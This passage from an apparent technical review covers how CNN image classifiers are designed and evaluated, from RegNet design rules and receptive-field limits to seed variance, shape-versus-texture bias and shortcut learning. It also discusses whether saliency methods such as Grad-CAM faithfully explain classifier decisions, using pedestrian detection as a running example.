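Researchers also still generate architectures at random. In *On the Architectural Complexity of Neural Networks*, Cooper, Meyer and colleagues (2026) generated 3,028 architectures from unusual mathematical operations and trained them on small images. One with fewer than 200,000 weights scored 65.52% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, while MobileNetV2, a common lightweight CNN with 2.5 million weights, scored 64.29%. They used no hypothesis about images to guide the sampling, and they state that their framework gives no insight into how the networks function or train.

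### Rules from populations of networks

A search ends with one network, and the designer can't tell which of its features made it win. Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, therefore looked for patterns that many good networks share. They started with CNNs made of four stages, each a series of identical blocks. Each stage had four settings, including the number of blocks and their width, and the 16 settings together allowed about 10¹⁸ possible networks.

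"Designing Network Design Spaces" sampled 500 networks that needed similar amounts of computation from a broad set of possible architectures, trained each briefly on ImageNet, and recorded the distribution of errors. It then imposed a restriction on the set, sampled another 500 networks, and compared the two distributions. If the errors had not become worse, it kept the restriction. Using the same internal proportions for the blocks in every stage made practically no difference. Requiring the width to grow from stage to stage clearly helped, and so did requiring the number of blocks to grow.

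In the 20 best networks that remained, the width grew roughly in a straight line. Numbering the blocks j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the line is

u_j = w₀ + w_a · j

where w₀ is the initial width and w_a the slope. All blocks in a stage must have the same width, however, so the final step rounds each u_j to w₀ multiplied by a whole power of a third number, w_m. (The rounding applies to the exponent.) Take w₀ = w_a = 48, w_m = 2 and eleven blocks. The line gives 48, 96, 144 and so on up to 528. After rounding, the network has one block of width 48, one of 96, three of 192 and six of 384. Radosavovic and colleagues call networks of this form RegNets. Six settings describe one completely, and about 3 × 10⁸ combinations remain.

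Some of the regularities contradicted common practice. The best networks had about 20 blocks whatever the computing budget, whereas designers usually add depth when more computation is available. Enlarging the input image, as the EfficientNet recipe does, made the results worse. An inverted bottleneck also made them slightly worse, yet two years later it improved ConvNeXt's accuracy by 0.1 points. Both findings could be right, because the rest of the network was different in each case.

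Radosavovic and colleagues also retrained existing networks with their own plain training procedure. This raised the ImageNet error of the mid-sized EfficientNet-B4 from the published 17.4% to 21.2%, while a RegNet needing about the same computation had an error of 20.6%. The training procedure thus accounted for 3.8 points and the architecture for 0.6. Among the smallest networks, the EfficientNet still had the lower error, 24.9% against 25.9%.

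These rules are better supported than a single winning design. RegNets still outperformed the unrestricted networks with longer training, more computation, a fifth stage and other types of block. But the experiments that produced the rules all used ImageNet, and nobody has derived the straight line from the properties of images. An engineer building a pedestrian detector can take the line as a good starting point but would still have to test it on street scenes.

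### Predicting useless layers

A rule based on receptive fields comes closer to giving a reason. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, argue that designers commonly use too many layers, and that simple arithmetic can identify the surplus before any training. The receptive field of layer l, measured as the side of a square in pixels, is

r_l = r_(l−1) + (k_l − 1) · (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

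Here k_l is the side of the filter and the stride is the number of positions by which it moves at each step. The calculation starts from r₀ = 1, a single pixel. In VGG16, the 16-layer version of VGG, every convolution has k = 3 and stride 1, and every pooling layer has k = 2 and stride 2, so each pooling layer doubles the rate at which the field grows:

| Layer | Product of earlier strides | Field of its input | Field of its output |
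|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| conv1_2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| pooling | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| conv2_1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| conv2_2 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| pooling | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| conv3_1 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| conv3_2 | 4 | 24 | 32 |
| conv3_3 | 4 | 32 | 40 |
| pooling | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| conv4_1 | 8 | 44 | 60 |

When images are 32 pixels square, as in CIFAR-10, the values that enter conv4_1 have a receptive field 44 pixels wide, so each can already depend on the whole image. Combining neighbouring values then adds no information from a wider area. Richter and colleagues predict that a layer contributes nothing useful if the receptive field of its input is larger than the image. Here that prediction covers conv4_1 and the five convolutional layers after it. In the standard VGG16, these six layers hold about 88% of the convolutional weights.

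The prediction could fail, since a layer could still compute something new from information it already has. To test it, Richter and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each layer. In four VGG networks of different depths, the probes' accuracy rose up to the predicted border and then stopped improving. The result held on a second set of images of the same size. In ResNets, where skip connections create many paths through the network, the prediction held when it was based on the path with the smallest receptive field.

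They then cut off all the layers the rule had marked as useless, attached a simple output layer and trained each shortened network ten times. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in every case they tested, so the extra layers had slightly reduced accuracy as well as wasting computation.

In *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance*, Richter and Pal (2022) use a slightly different condition, under which a layer is unproductive if its input field is at least as large as the image. With 32-pixel images, this already marks conv3_3 as unproductive, because its input field is exactly 32 pixels. The earlier measurements on VGG16 better fit the stricter condition that the input field must be larger than the image, because the unproductive part began at conv4_1, the eighth convolutional layer. Richter and Pal call their analysis an oversimplification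 and cite evidence that the area that actually influences a unit is considerably smaller than the formula gives.

Richter and Pal found that several well-known networks have receptive fields too large for the images they were designed for, although under the rule nothing should be removed from VGG16 on images 224 pixels square. They made the fields grow more slowly, mostly by reducing a stride from 2 to 1, and accuracy on ImageNet improved for every network they changed. NASNet-A, which was found by automated search, improved from 75.1% to 78.0% with the same training, and the smallest ConvNeXt gained one point over its published score. For each EfficientNet, they trained one version with less downsampling and another with fewer layers, some of them wider, and both beat the original. They trained only one modified version of every other network, so they were not picking the best of many attempts.

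However, a smaller stride also leaves larger feature maps, so both of these networks then needed about four times the computation, which may have produced part of the gain. EfficientNet-B3 gives some reason to suspect this, because reducing its downsampling raised its accuracy by 1.2 points even though it had no underused layers according to the rule. EfficientNet-B2, which did have underused layers, gained about the same, 1.1 points. The next two larger versions also had no underused layers, but they gained only 0.4 and 0.2 points, which fits Richter and Pal's explanation better.

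The mismatch between network and image size can also distort comparisons between architectures. When Richter and colleagues removed the first two downsampling layers from an 18-layer ResNet, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 84.61% to 91.95%. Cooper and colleagues' small network outperformed MobileNetV2 on 32-pixel images, but MobileNetV2, like ResNet, was designed for much larger ones. Image size may therefore explain part of the difference in performance.

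*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (Richter, Shenk and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure called saturation to help choose a layer's width, or number of filters, which receptive fields don't indicate. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 numbers at each position, but these often vary together. If 16 independent combinations capture nearly all the variation, the saturation is 16/64, or 25%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet had low saturation. Halving its filters slightly improved its accuracy and halved the computation, but keeping only an eighth of them made its accuracy much worse. An average saturation of 20 to 30% worked best in these experiments. An engineer choosing between 64 and 128 filters could use this range as a guide, but would first have to train a network to measure its saturation.

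### Seven architectures in a model vehicle

All these experiments rank networks by their scores on stored images. Teti, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures in an Autonomous Vehicle*, examined whether such scores predict how well a network drives. They used a small remote-controlled vehicle on an indoor track about 3.5 metres long. People first drove the vehicle to collect about 250,000 camera frames, each labelled with the driver's action: forward, backward, pivot left or pivot right.

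Seven networks learned to predict the action from the image. They included AlexNet, VGG-16, a 26-layer ResNet, Inception-V3 (a CNN with parallel branches) and a fully connected network. Each learned from three kinds of input: single grey frames, single colour frames, and stacks of three successive grey frames. Because the experiment tested direct steering, its results may not carry over to a network that labels pedestrians.

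Teti and colleagues measured each network's loss on about 7,000 frames from a separate human drive, and then let it attempt 40 laps. Apart from the fully connected network, most had similar losses but drove very differently. With stacked frames, Inception-V3 and VGG-16 had the same loss, but Inception-V3 completed 50% of its laps and VGG-16 completed 95%. AlexNet with colour frames had one of the worst losses, but it was the only network to complete all 40 laps.

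The loss still accounted for 46% of the variance in success across networks and inputs. In a second test, with a differently shaped track, unfamiliar obstacles and another vehicle of the same model, it accounted for 34%. AlexNet again did best but completed only 55% of its laps, while the ResNet completed 25%. The study does not report training any network more than once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training rather than to the architecture.

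Teti and colleagues attribute the gap to the feedback loop between the network and the camera. The stored frames were recorded while a human driver kept the vehicle in a sensible position. When a network steers, a small error changes the next image, and further errors can take the vehicle to places where no human had driven it. Recordings from a camera above the track are consistent with this explanation, since most of the successful networks followed similar paths while the ResNet took a very different one. Processing speed also mattered. One recurrent network could process only 18 colour frames a second, although the camera delivered 30, and a loss computed on stored frames does not measure this delay.

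Even the success rate on the track doesn't show how a network fails. A lap counted as failed if the vehicle hit the wall, turned round and went the wrong way three times, or rocked back and forth for ten seconds. On a road, the first of these could kill someone, while the last would mostly hold up the drivers behind. Similarly, benchmark accuracy can show that one architecture mislabels fewer pedestrians than another, but not which pedestrians it mislabels.

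## Experiments on what equally accurate networks learn

Two networks with the same benchmark accuracy can mislabel different images, and they can use different features to assign the same label. The simplest way to find out how much such networks differ is to train one architecture many times, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images.

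### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet 50 times, with a different random seed each time. They also took a much larger ResNet, already trained on another image collection, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains artificially corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

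| Test images | ResNet-50 | Larger ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The choice of seed hardly affects accuracy on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the standard deviation is 2.4 points, so most of the ResNet-50s score between 15% and 25% if the scores follow a bell curve. Accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which networks would do well on the corrupted ones, since every correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. This isn't very surprising, because the scores on ordinary images were so close together. The larger ResNet beat the ResNet-50 in every row, so accuracy on ordinary images may still help an engineer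 choose between two training procedures, but it is of little use for choosing among networks trained with the same procedure.

A training procedure can yield many networks that have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently under distribution shift, which D'Amour and colleagues call underspecification. This differs from a flaw in the training data that leads every network to learn the same faulty behaviour, which would make all 50 fail in the same way. When they fail to different degrees, the data and the procedure have not fully determined their behaviour, and the differences depend on the seed.

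Two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

In the same paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera. The networks' scores varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave equally reliable confidence values on the four familiar cameras, but the reliability differed clearly on the new one. Only 287 images came from the fifth camera, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample doesn't easily explain the larger variation. A carmaker that changed its camera supplier could similarly find that two pedestrian classifiers that were equally accurate with the old camera perform differently with the new one.

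### Are lucky networks better?

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, measured how much the random seed changes the standard accuracy score. He trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, and its accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. On ImageNet, he used 50 seeds for each of three pretrained networks, and each network's best and worst runs differed by 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points. Each network's runs started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so Picard suspects that training from scratch would give a wider spread.

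Computer vision researchers commonly accept a gain of half a percentage point on ImageNet as a real improvement, so a team that tries many variants of a design and publishes the best one may be reporting the effect of a lucky random seed. Averaging over repeated runs, as "A ConvNet for the 2020s" does, matters because several of the steps from ResNet to ConvNeXt changed accuracy by only 0.1 points.

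In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether a network that scores well after a lucky training run is actually better. He trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst networks were 1.4 percentage points apart. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The top quarter of networks on the first half had almost no advantage on the second, where their average accuracy was only 0.02 points higher than that of the other networks.

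Jordan explains this by treating each test image as a biased coin. Let ε_i be the share of networks that mislabel image i. If a network's error on one image has no bearing on its errors on the others, the variance of the error rate on n test images is

(1/n²) Σ ε_i (1 − ε_i)

For CIFAR-10 this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The remaining variance estimates the real differences between the networks, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points (√(0.149² − 0.145²)).

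This is a good answer to the worry that some seeds give much better networks, at least for networks that have trained long enough and images from the same source as the training data. Jordan found real differences, with a standard deviation of 0.52 points, between networks trained for four passes through the training images instead of 64, so some of the spread in Picard's short runs may be real too. A lucky score can still mislead readers of a benchmark table.

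Jordan found the same exception as D'Amour and colleagues, although his finding seems at first to contradict theirs. He trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet and estimated the real differences between them on several sets of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketch-like images. Seeds therefore matter little for images like those in training and noticeably more for images unlike them, and Jordan writes that he doesn't know why.

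A network's score on ImageNet-Sketch was practically uncorrelated with its score on ObjectNet, so choosing the network that copes best with one distribution shift may not help with another. If an engineer trained 50 pedestrian classifiers and kept the one that did best in snow, it might be no better than average in fog.

Fixing the seed makes training repeatable only if everything else stays exactly the same. Jordan trained pairs of networks from the same seed, but multiplied a single initial weight in one network of each pair by 1.001. After long training, the paired networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, almost as often as networks with different seeds (5.19%).

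Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated how large a lead is needed to say that one medical imaging network is better than another. They assumed that random seeds move each network's true score with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two networks then has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4 points even on an infinitely large test set, and a network that leads by one point would be the worse one about a quarter of the time. Their results suggest that a lead of more than three points is needed for confidence.

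Jordan's work gives a reason to think this is too pessimistic. The one-point figure comes from studies with test sets of at most a few hundred images, where much of the variation between seeds is probably like coin flipping and shrinks as the test set grows. Sanchez and colleagues accept that they may overestimate the problem for large test sets, but they expect variation within subgroups to remain substantial. For a car, the subgroups (children, wheelchair users, people at night) matter most.

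All these retraining experiments show that equally accurate networks can behave differently, but because they only count errors, they don't show which behaviour is dangerous. To find out what a network has learned, researchers have to change the images.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether CNNs recognise objects by shape, as people mostly do. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. In this cue-conflict test, "cat" counted as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. They counted any other answer as an error and left it out of the comparison. The test had 1,280 such images and 16 possible answers.

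People chose the shape in 95.9% of the decisions that counted. The share was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet (an early Inception network) and 42.9% for AlexNet.

The architecture doesn't force a network to prefer texture over shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. The share of its decisions based on shape rose to 81%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised accuracy to 76.7%. Using this last network in an object detector also raised the detection score on Pascal VOC, a standard dataset, from 70.7 to 75.1.

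A network can do fairly well on ordinary ImageNet without learning whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested a version of ResNet-50 with receptive fields limited to nine by nine pixels, too small to take in the outline of most objects. The correct label was among its five highest-scoring ones for 70% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the normal network. On the repainted images, the figure was 10% for the restricted network and 79% for the normal one.

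The cue-conflict test has drawn criticism because the borrowed texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape appears only once. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that starts with a white background and gradually restores the texture. The more texture the background contained, the more often a ResNet-50 classified the image by its texture, so the cue-conflict test partly measures how much of each cue is in the image.

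Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make the same objection and add two more. The borrowed textures still contain colours and pieces of outline, so a "texture" decision may rest on those instead. The human participants answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

Their own test removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges. They showed 800 images to 20 people and a range of networks. The last three columns give the share of the original accuracy that remained.

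| | Original accuracy | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 93.2% | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.4% | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% |

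Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to which features a network depends on. The last four networks are within half a point of one another on the original images, but on finely shuffled images EfficientNetV2 keeps 42% of its accuracy and the others keep over 60%. The two ResNet-50s differ even more, although they have the same architecture.

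The comparison between shape and texture is less secure because the two treatments were not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger texture filter might have reduced the networks' accuracy more. Shuffling also creates straight edges that no natural image has, and some modern training procedures include images with squares cut out of them, which may have prepared those networks for the test.

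Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with bottles as a bottle texture, though each bottle plainly has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call much of that information local shape. Either way, a CNN with basic training depends on small details far more than a person does. It would be useful to know which details a pedestrian classifier depends on, but neither study used street scenes. Burgert and colleagues did find differences between subjects, with networks trained on satellite images depending more on texture and those trained on medical images depending more on colour.

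### Confident labels from a few pixels

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but does not define the class. For example, a network for detecting skin cancer relied on the rulers in the photographs, because dermatologists tend to place a ruler beside a mole that already worries them. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for shortcuts that, unlike a ruler, mean nothing to a human viewer.

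Their method searches for a sufficient input subset, a minimal set of pixels S for which

f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with all the other pixels masked, f_c is the network's confidence in class c, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. The search begins with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least. The pixels that survive longest form the subset.

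On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5% of the pixels (about 50 of 1,024) were enough on average for 99% confidence, and they were scattered in patterns that made no sense to people. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in a part of the image that contains nothing meaningful. They also trained new networks on only these sparse images, and those networks lost little accuracy on equally sparse test images. They did the same on ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, where the sufficient pixels often lay along the border of the picture, which usually shows only background.

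The selection of border pixels needs to be interpreted with some caution. For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the chosen pixels also clustered along the bottom edge, but Carter and colleagues traced this to how their search broke ties between equally unimportant pixels.

The network also may not rely on a sufficient subset when it has the whole image. Masking produces images unlike any in the training set, and the search selects those on which confidence stays high. The success of the newly trained networks is stronger evidence that the pixels carry real information about the class. But the pixels were selected using the first network, so their positions may carry information about its prediction.

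Carter and colleagues' most useful result for comparing networks is that the pixel subsets selected for one network don't transfer to another. One 18-layer ResNet correctly labelled 94.8% of the test images when it saw only the 5% of pixels selected for it. A second ResNet, with the same architecture but a different random initialisation, correctly labelled 25.8% from the same pixels, where guessing would give 10%. The two networks had learned to respond to different patterns, which could not have been inferred from their test scores. Combining several networks and randomly dropping input pixels during training each reduced the problem somewhat, but Carter and colleagues consider better training data the real remedy.

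### Images made from known rules

Nobody can list all the patterns in photographs that predict the label, so it is hard to tell which of them a network has learned. Lei, Zanchettin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Computational experiments with cellular-automata generated images reveal intrinsic limitations* by making images whose only pattern was one they had put there.

A cellular automaton is a rule for turning one row of cells into the next. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its new value depends on its own old value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with one entry for each of the eight combinations. This one has the name rule 30:

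```
old values:  111  110  101  100  011  010  001  000
new value:    0    0    0    1    1    1    1    0

row 1:  1 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 0
row 2:  1 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0
row 3:  1 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 1
```

The row wraps round, so its first and last cells are neighbours. Applying the rule 223 times to a random row of 224 cells gives a square image. Lei and colleagues shuffled the image's pixels to make a counterexample. Shuffling doesn't change the number of zeros and ones, so a network can tell the two images apart only by how neighbouring pixels relate. They trained VGG19, ResNet18 and GoogleNet to decide whether an image came from the rule or was shuffled.

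All three learned the simple rules almost perfectly. Lei and colleagues then made the rules harder by increasing the number of possible values per cell, n_s, and the number of neighbours that count, k. The table then needs n_s^(1+k) entries, and they measure its difficulty by the logarithm of that number:

S = (1 + k) ln n_s

Rule 30 has n_s = 2 and k = 2, so S = 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08. With three values per cell and two neighbours, S is 3.30, and with two values and 14 neighbours it is 10.4. The networks' errors for different combinations of n_s and k fell on a single sigmoid curve when plotted against S. The networks did well at low values of S, began to fail as S approached 10, and did no better than guessing at slightly higher values. Retraining all the weights, instead of only the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, moved the drop in performance to somewhat higher values of S and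 made it sharper.

Lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure. A table with S = 10 has about 22,000 entries, and 4,000 images contain about 200 million applications of the rule, or about 9,000 per entry if all entries come up equally often. Lei and colleagues also report that more images would probably not have helped.

The experiment shows that these three networks, trained this way, can't learn some local patterns. It doesn't show that pedestrians are too complicated for CNNs, and S can't be calculated for a street scene. The entries in these tables are random, so in a large table most of the neighbours give almost no information until the network has all of them, as in the parity task from the theory of hierarchical data. In a picture of a pedestrian, a shoe or a hand is already a clue.

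### Competition between two patterns

Lei and colleagues used the same images for a controlled test of shortcuts. They filled the left part of each image using one rule and the right part using another, so either part was enough to give the right answer. They paired easy rules with hard ones, and divided the image either equally or 80 to 20. GoogleNet's accuracy was mostly close to its accuracy on the easier rule alone, whichever side that rule was on and even when it filled only a fifth of the image. When the two rules were about equally hard, the network did worse than it did on the easier one alone.

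Lei and colleagues call shortcut learning unavoidable in CNNs, which is a strong claim to base on this setup. Once a network has learned the easy rule, it answers nearly every question correctly, so learning the other rule would barely reduce the training loss. Both rules were also valid here, whereas a shortcut on the road is a problem because it stops working. If most pedestrians in a training set are on zebra crossings, a classifier could learn only the stripes, which are a simpler pattern than a human body. It would then do well on a test set from the same streets but badly wherever people cross without markings. The experiment makes this kind of failure more plausible, but it can't show how often real road datasets contain such a pattern.

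Engineers might hope to detect the stripes with an attribution map, which marks how much each image region contributed to the classifier's output. Lei and colleagues tested several methods for making these maps. They divided each image into quarters and left the first untouched. They shuffled the rows of the second, the columns of the third, and both the rows and columns of the fourth. A good map should give the most weight to the untouched quarter and the least to the fully shuffled one.

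The results depended on the architecture. On VGG19, most gradient-based methods passed, and several gave the untouched quarter about five times as much weight as the fully shuffled one. On fully retrained versions of GoogleNet and ResNet18, only two methods passed. Three others, which alter parts of the image, failed. When the untouched quarter moved from image to image, as a pedestrian would, the maps generally became less clear.

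The test assumes that the networks relied mainly on the untouched quarter. This is likely, because that quarter held the most information, but a quarter with shuffled rows or columns can keep some of the pattern, and a fifth of an image had already been enough for GoogleNet. If a map highlights another quarter, the method that produced the map may be wrong, or the network may have used that quarter.

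## Methods that explain a classifier's decisions

Attribution maps are one of several ways to explain a trained network. Other methods test whether the network represents a concept such as "leg", or try to work out what its individual units compute. Lei and colleagues used cellular-automaton images to show that the same attribution method can work on one architecture and fail on another, so an engineer needs evidence that a method works on a pedestrian classifier's architecture before relying on its explanations.

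### Covering part of the image

The simplest way to make an attribution map is occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. If the probability drops sharply when the square covers a region, the label depends on that region. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian" so much that "tennis ball" became the most probable label.

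In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the bodywork, but covering a wheel lowered the score for the correct label the most. A strong response inside a network therefore does not prove that the label depends on it.

Occlusion works with any classifier, because it needs only the input and the output. However, it is slow, since moving a 32-pixel square in steps of eight pixels across a 224 × 224 image takes 25 × 25 = 625 runs of the network. The square's own appearance can also affect the result, since a grey block on a road might resemble a post or the back of a van. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses a patch of random pixels instead, but no filling makes the covered image look like a normal photograph. If the classifier can recognise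 a pedestrian from either leg, covering one leg at a time will suggest that neither matters.

### Grad-CAM

Gradients take much less computation. Backpropagation can give the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass, though the resulting maps are often noisy. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still record positions but respond to parts of objects, which are larger and more meaningful than single pixels.

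Let A_k be the k-th feature map of that layer, Z the number of positions in it, and y the score for the class of interest before the softmax. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight, which is the average gradient of the score over all positions:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative values with 0:

L = ReLU( Σ α_k A_k )

Suppose the layer has only two feature maps, each two by two, and the class is "pedestrian":

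```
map 1    gradients       map 2    gradients
4  0     0.8  0.4        0  3     -0.3  -0.1
2  0     0.6  0.2        1  2     -0.5  -0.3
```

The gradients average 0.5 for map 1 and −0.3 for map 2, so stronger responses in map 1 raise the pedestrian score and stronger responses in map 2 lower it. The weighted sum and the final map are:

```
0.5 × map 1 - 0.3 × map 2      after the ReLU
2.0  -0.9                      2.0  0
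0.7  -0.6                      0.7  0
```

Software enlarges this result to the size of the image and displays it as a heat map. In this example, the map highlights the left half, most strongly at the top. Reversing the signs of the gradients gives a map of the evidence against the class, here with values of 0.9 and 0.6 in the right half and 0 in the left.

In VGG-16, the last convolutional feature maps have 14 by 14 cells, so for a 224 by 224 pixel image each cell corresponds to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. A distant pedestrian could fit into one or two cells, and a map at this resolution would not show whether the legs or the pavement mattered to the classification.

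Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images and found a rank correlation of 0.254. The correlation with occlusion was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients for each pixel but discards negative ones at every ReLU. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network than guided backpropagation. But 0.254 is still low on a scale where 1 means the same ranking, so an engineer who tried both Grad-CAM and occlusion would often get different answers about which part of an image mattered.

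People often judge a map by whether it looks sensible. In *Decoding CNN based Object Classifier Using Visualization*, Mukhopadhyay, Mukherjee and Biswas (2020) applied Grad-CAM to a VGG-16 trained on cars, motorcycles, bicycles and aircraft, as a step towards a detector for Indian roads. The maps highlighted the bonnets of cars and the tyres and engines of motorcycles. This is encouraging, but the only evidence is visual inspection, and some methods produce sensible-looking maps even for networks that have learned nothing.

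### Maps of scrambled networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the image, and recomputed the map after each step. A map that depends on the learned weights should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

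When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and neither did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation output by the Grad-CAM map to get finer detail. Both closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. If one of these methods traces the outline of a pedestrian, the map may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph.

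With integrated gradients, another common method, the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture after many more layers were randomized. The method multiplies a gradient by the image, so the image stays visible whatever the gradient is.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the outcome of these checks depends on the task. If an image contains just one object, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. The paper used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on these images because its maps picked out the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. An engineer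 should therefore run the checks on images like those the network will process, such as street scenes with several people and vehicles.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the checks from classifiers to detectors. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that the maps from its new attribution method change as expected when the weights of an 18-layer ResNet are randomized, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same for a type of transformer. Passing this check shows only that a map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the weights as a seed for drawing random dots would also pass. The transformer paper therefore goes too far when it infers from its result that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Failing the check is still a good reason to distrust a method.

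### What people conclude from maps

A faithful map is of little use if the engineer draws the wrong conclusion from it. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people pairs of maps, one from VGG-16 and one from the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both networks had labelled correctly. Participants rated which network seemed more reliable from −2 to 2, with positive scores favouring VGG-16. The average score was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so people could identify the better network without seeing any errors.

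But these two methods later failed the randomisation checks. The participants may have been responding to differences between the two architectures, which affect the maps even when the weights are random. The experiment also compared whole networks, whereas a safety engineer wants to know which images one network will fail on.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can tell from attribution maps what a network relies on. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others it was often a random word. They tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which had relied on the caption. Then 50 people judged from attribution maps whether the photograph or the caption mattered more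 to a network. The participants were right 52% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

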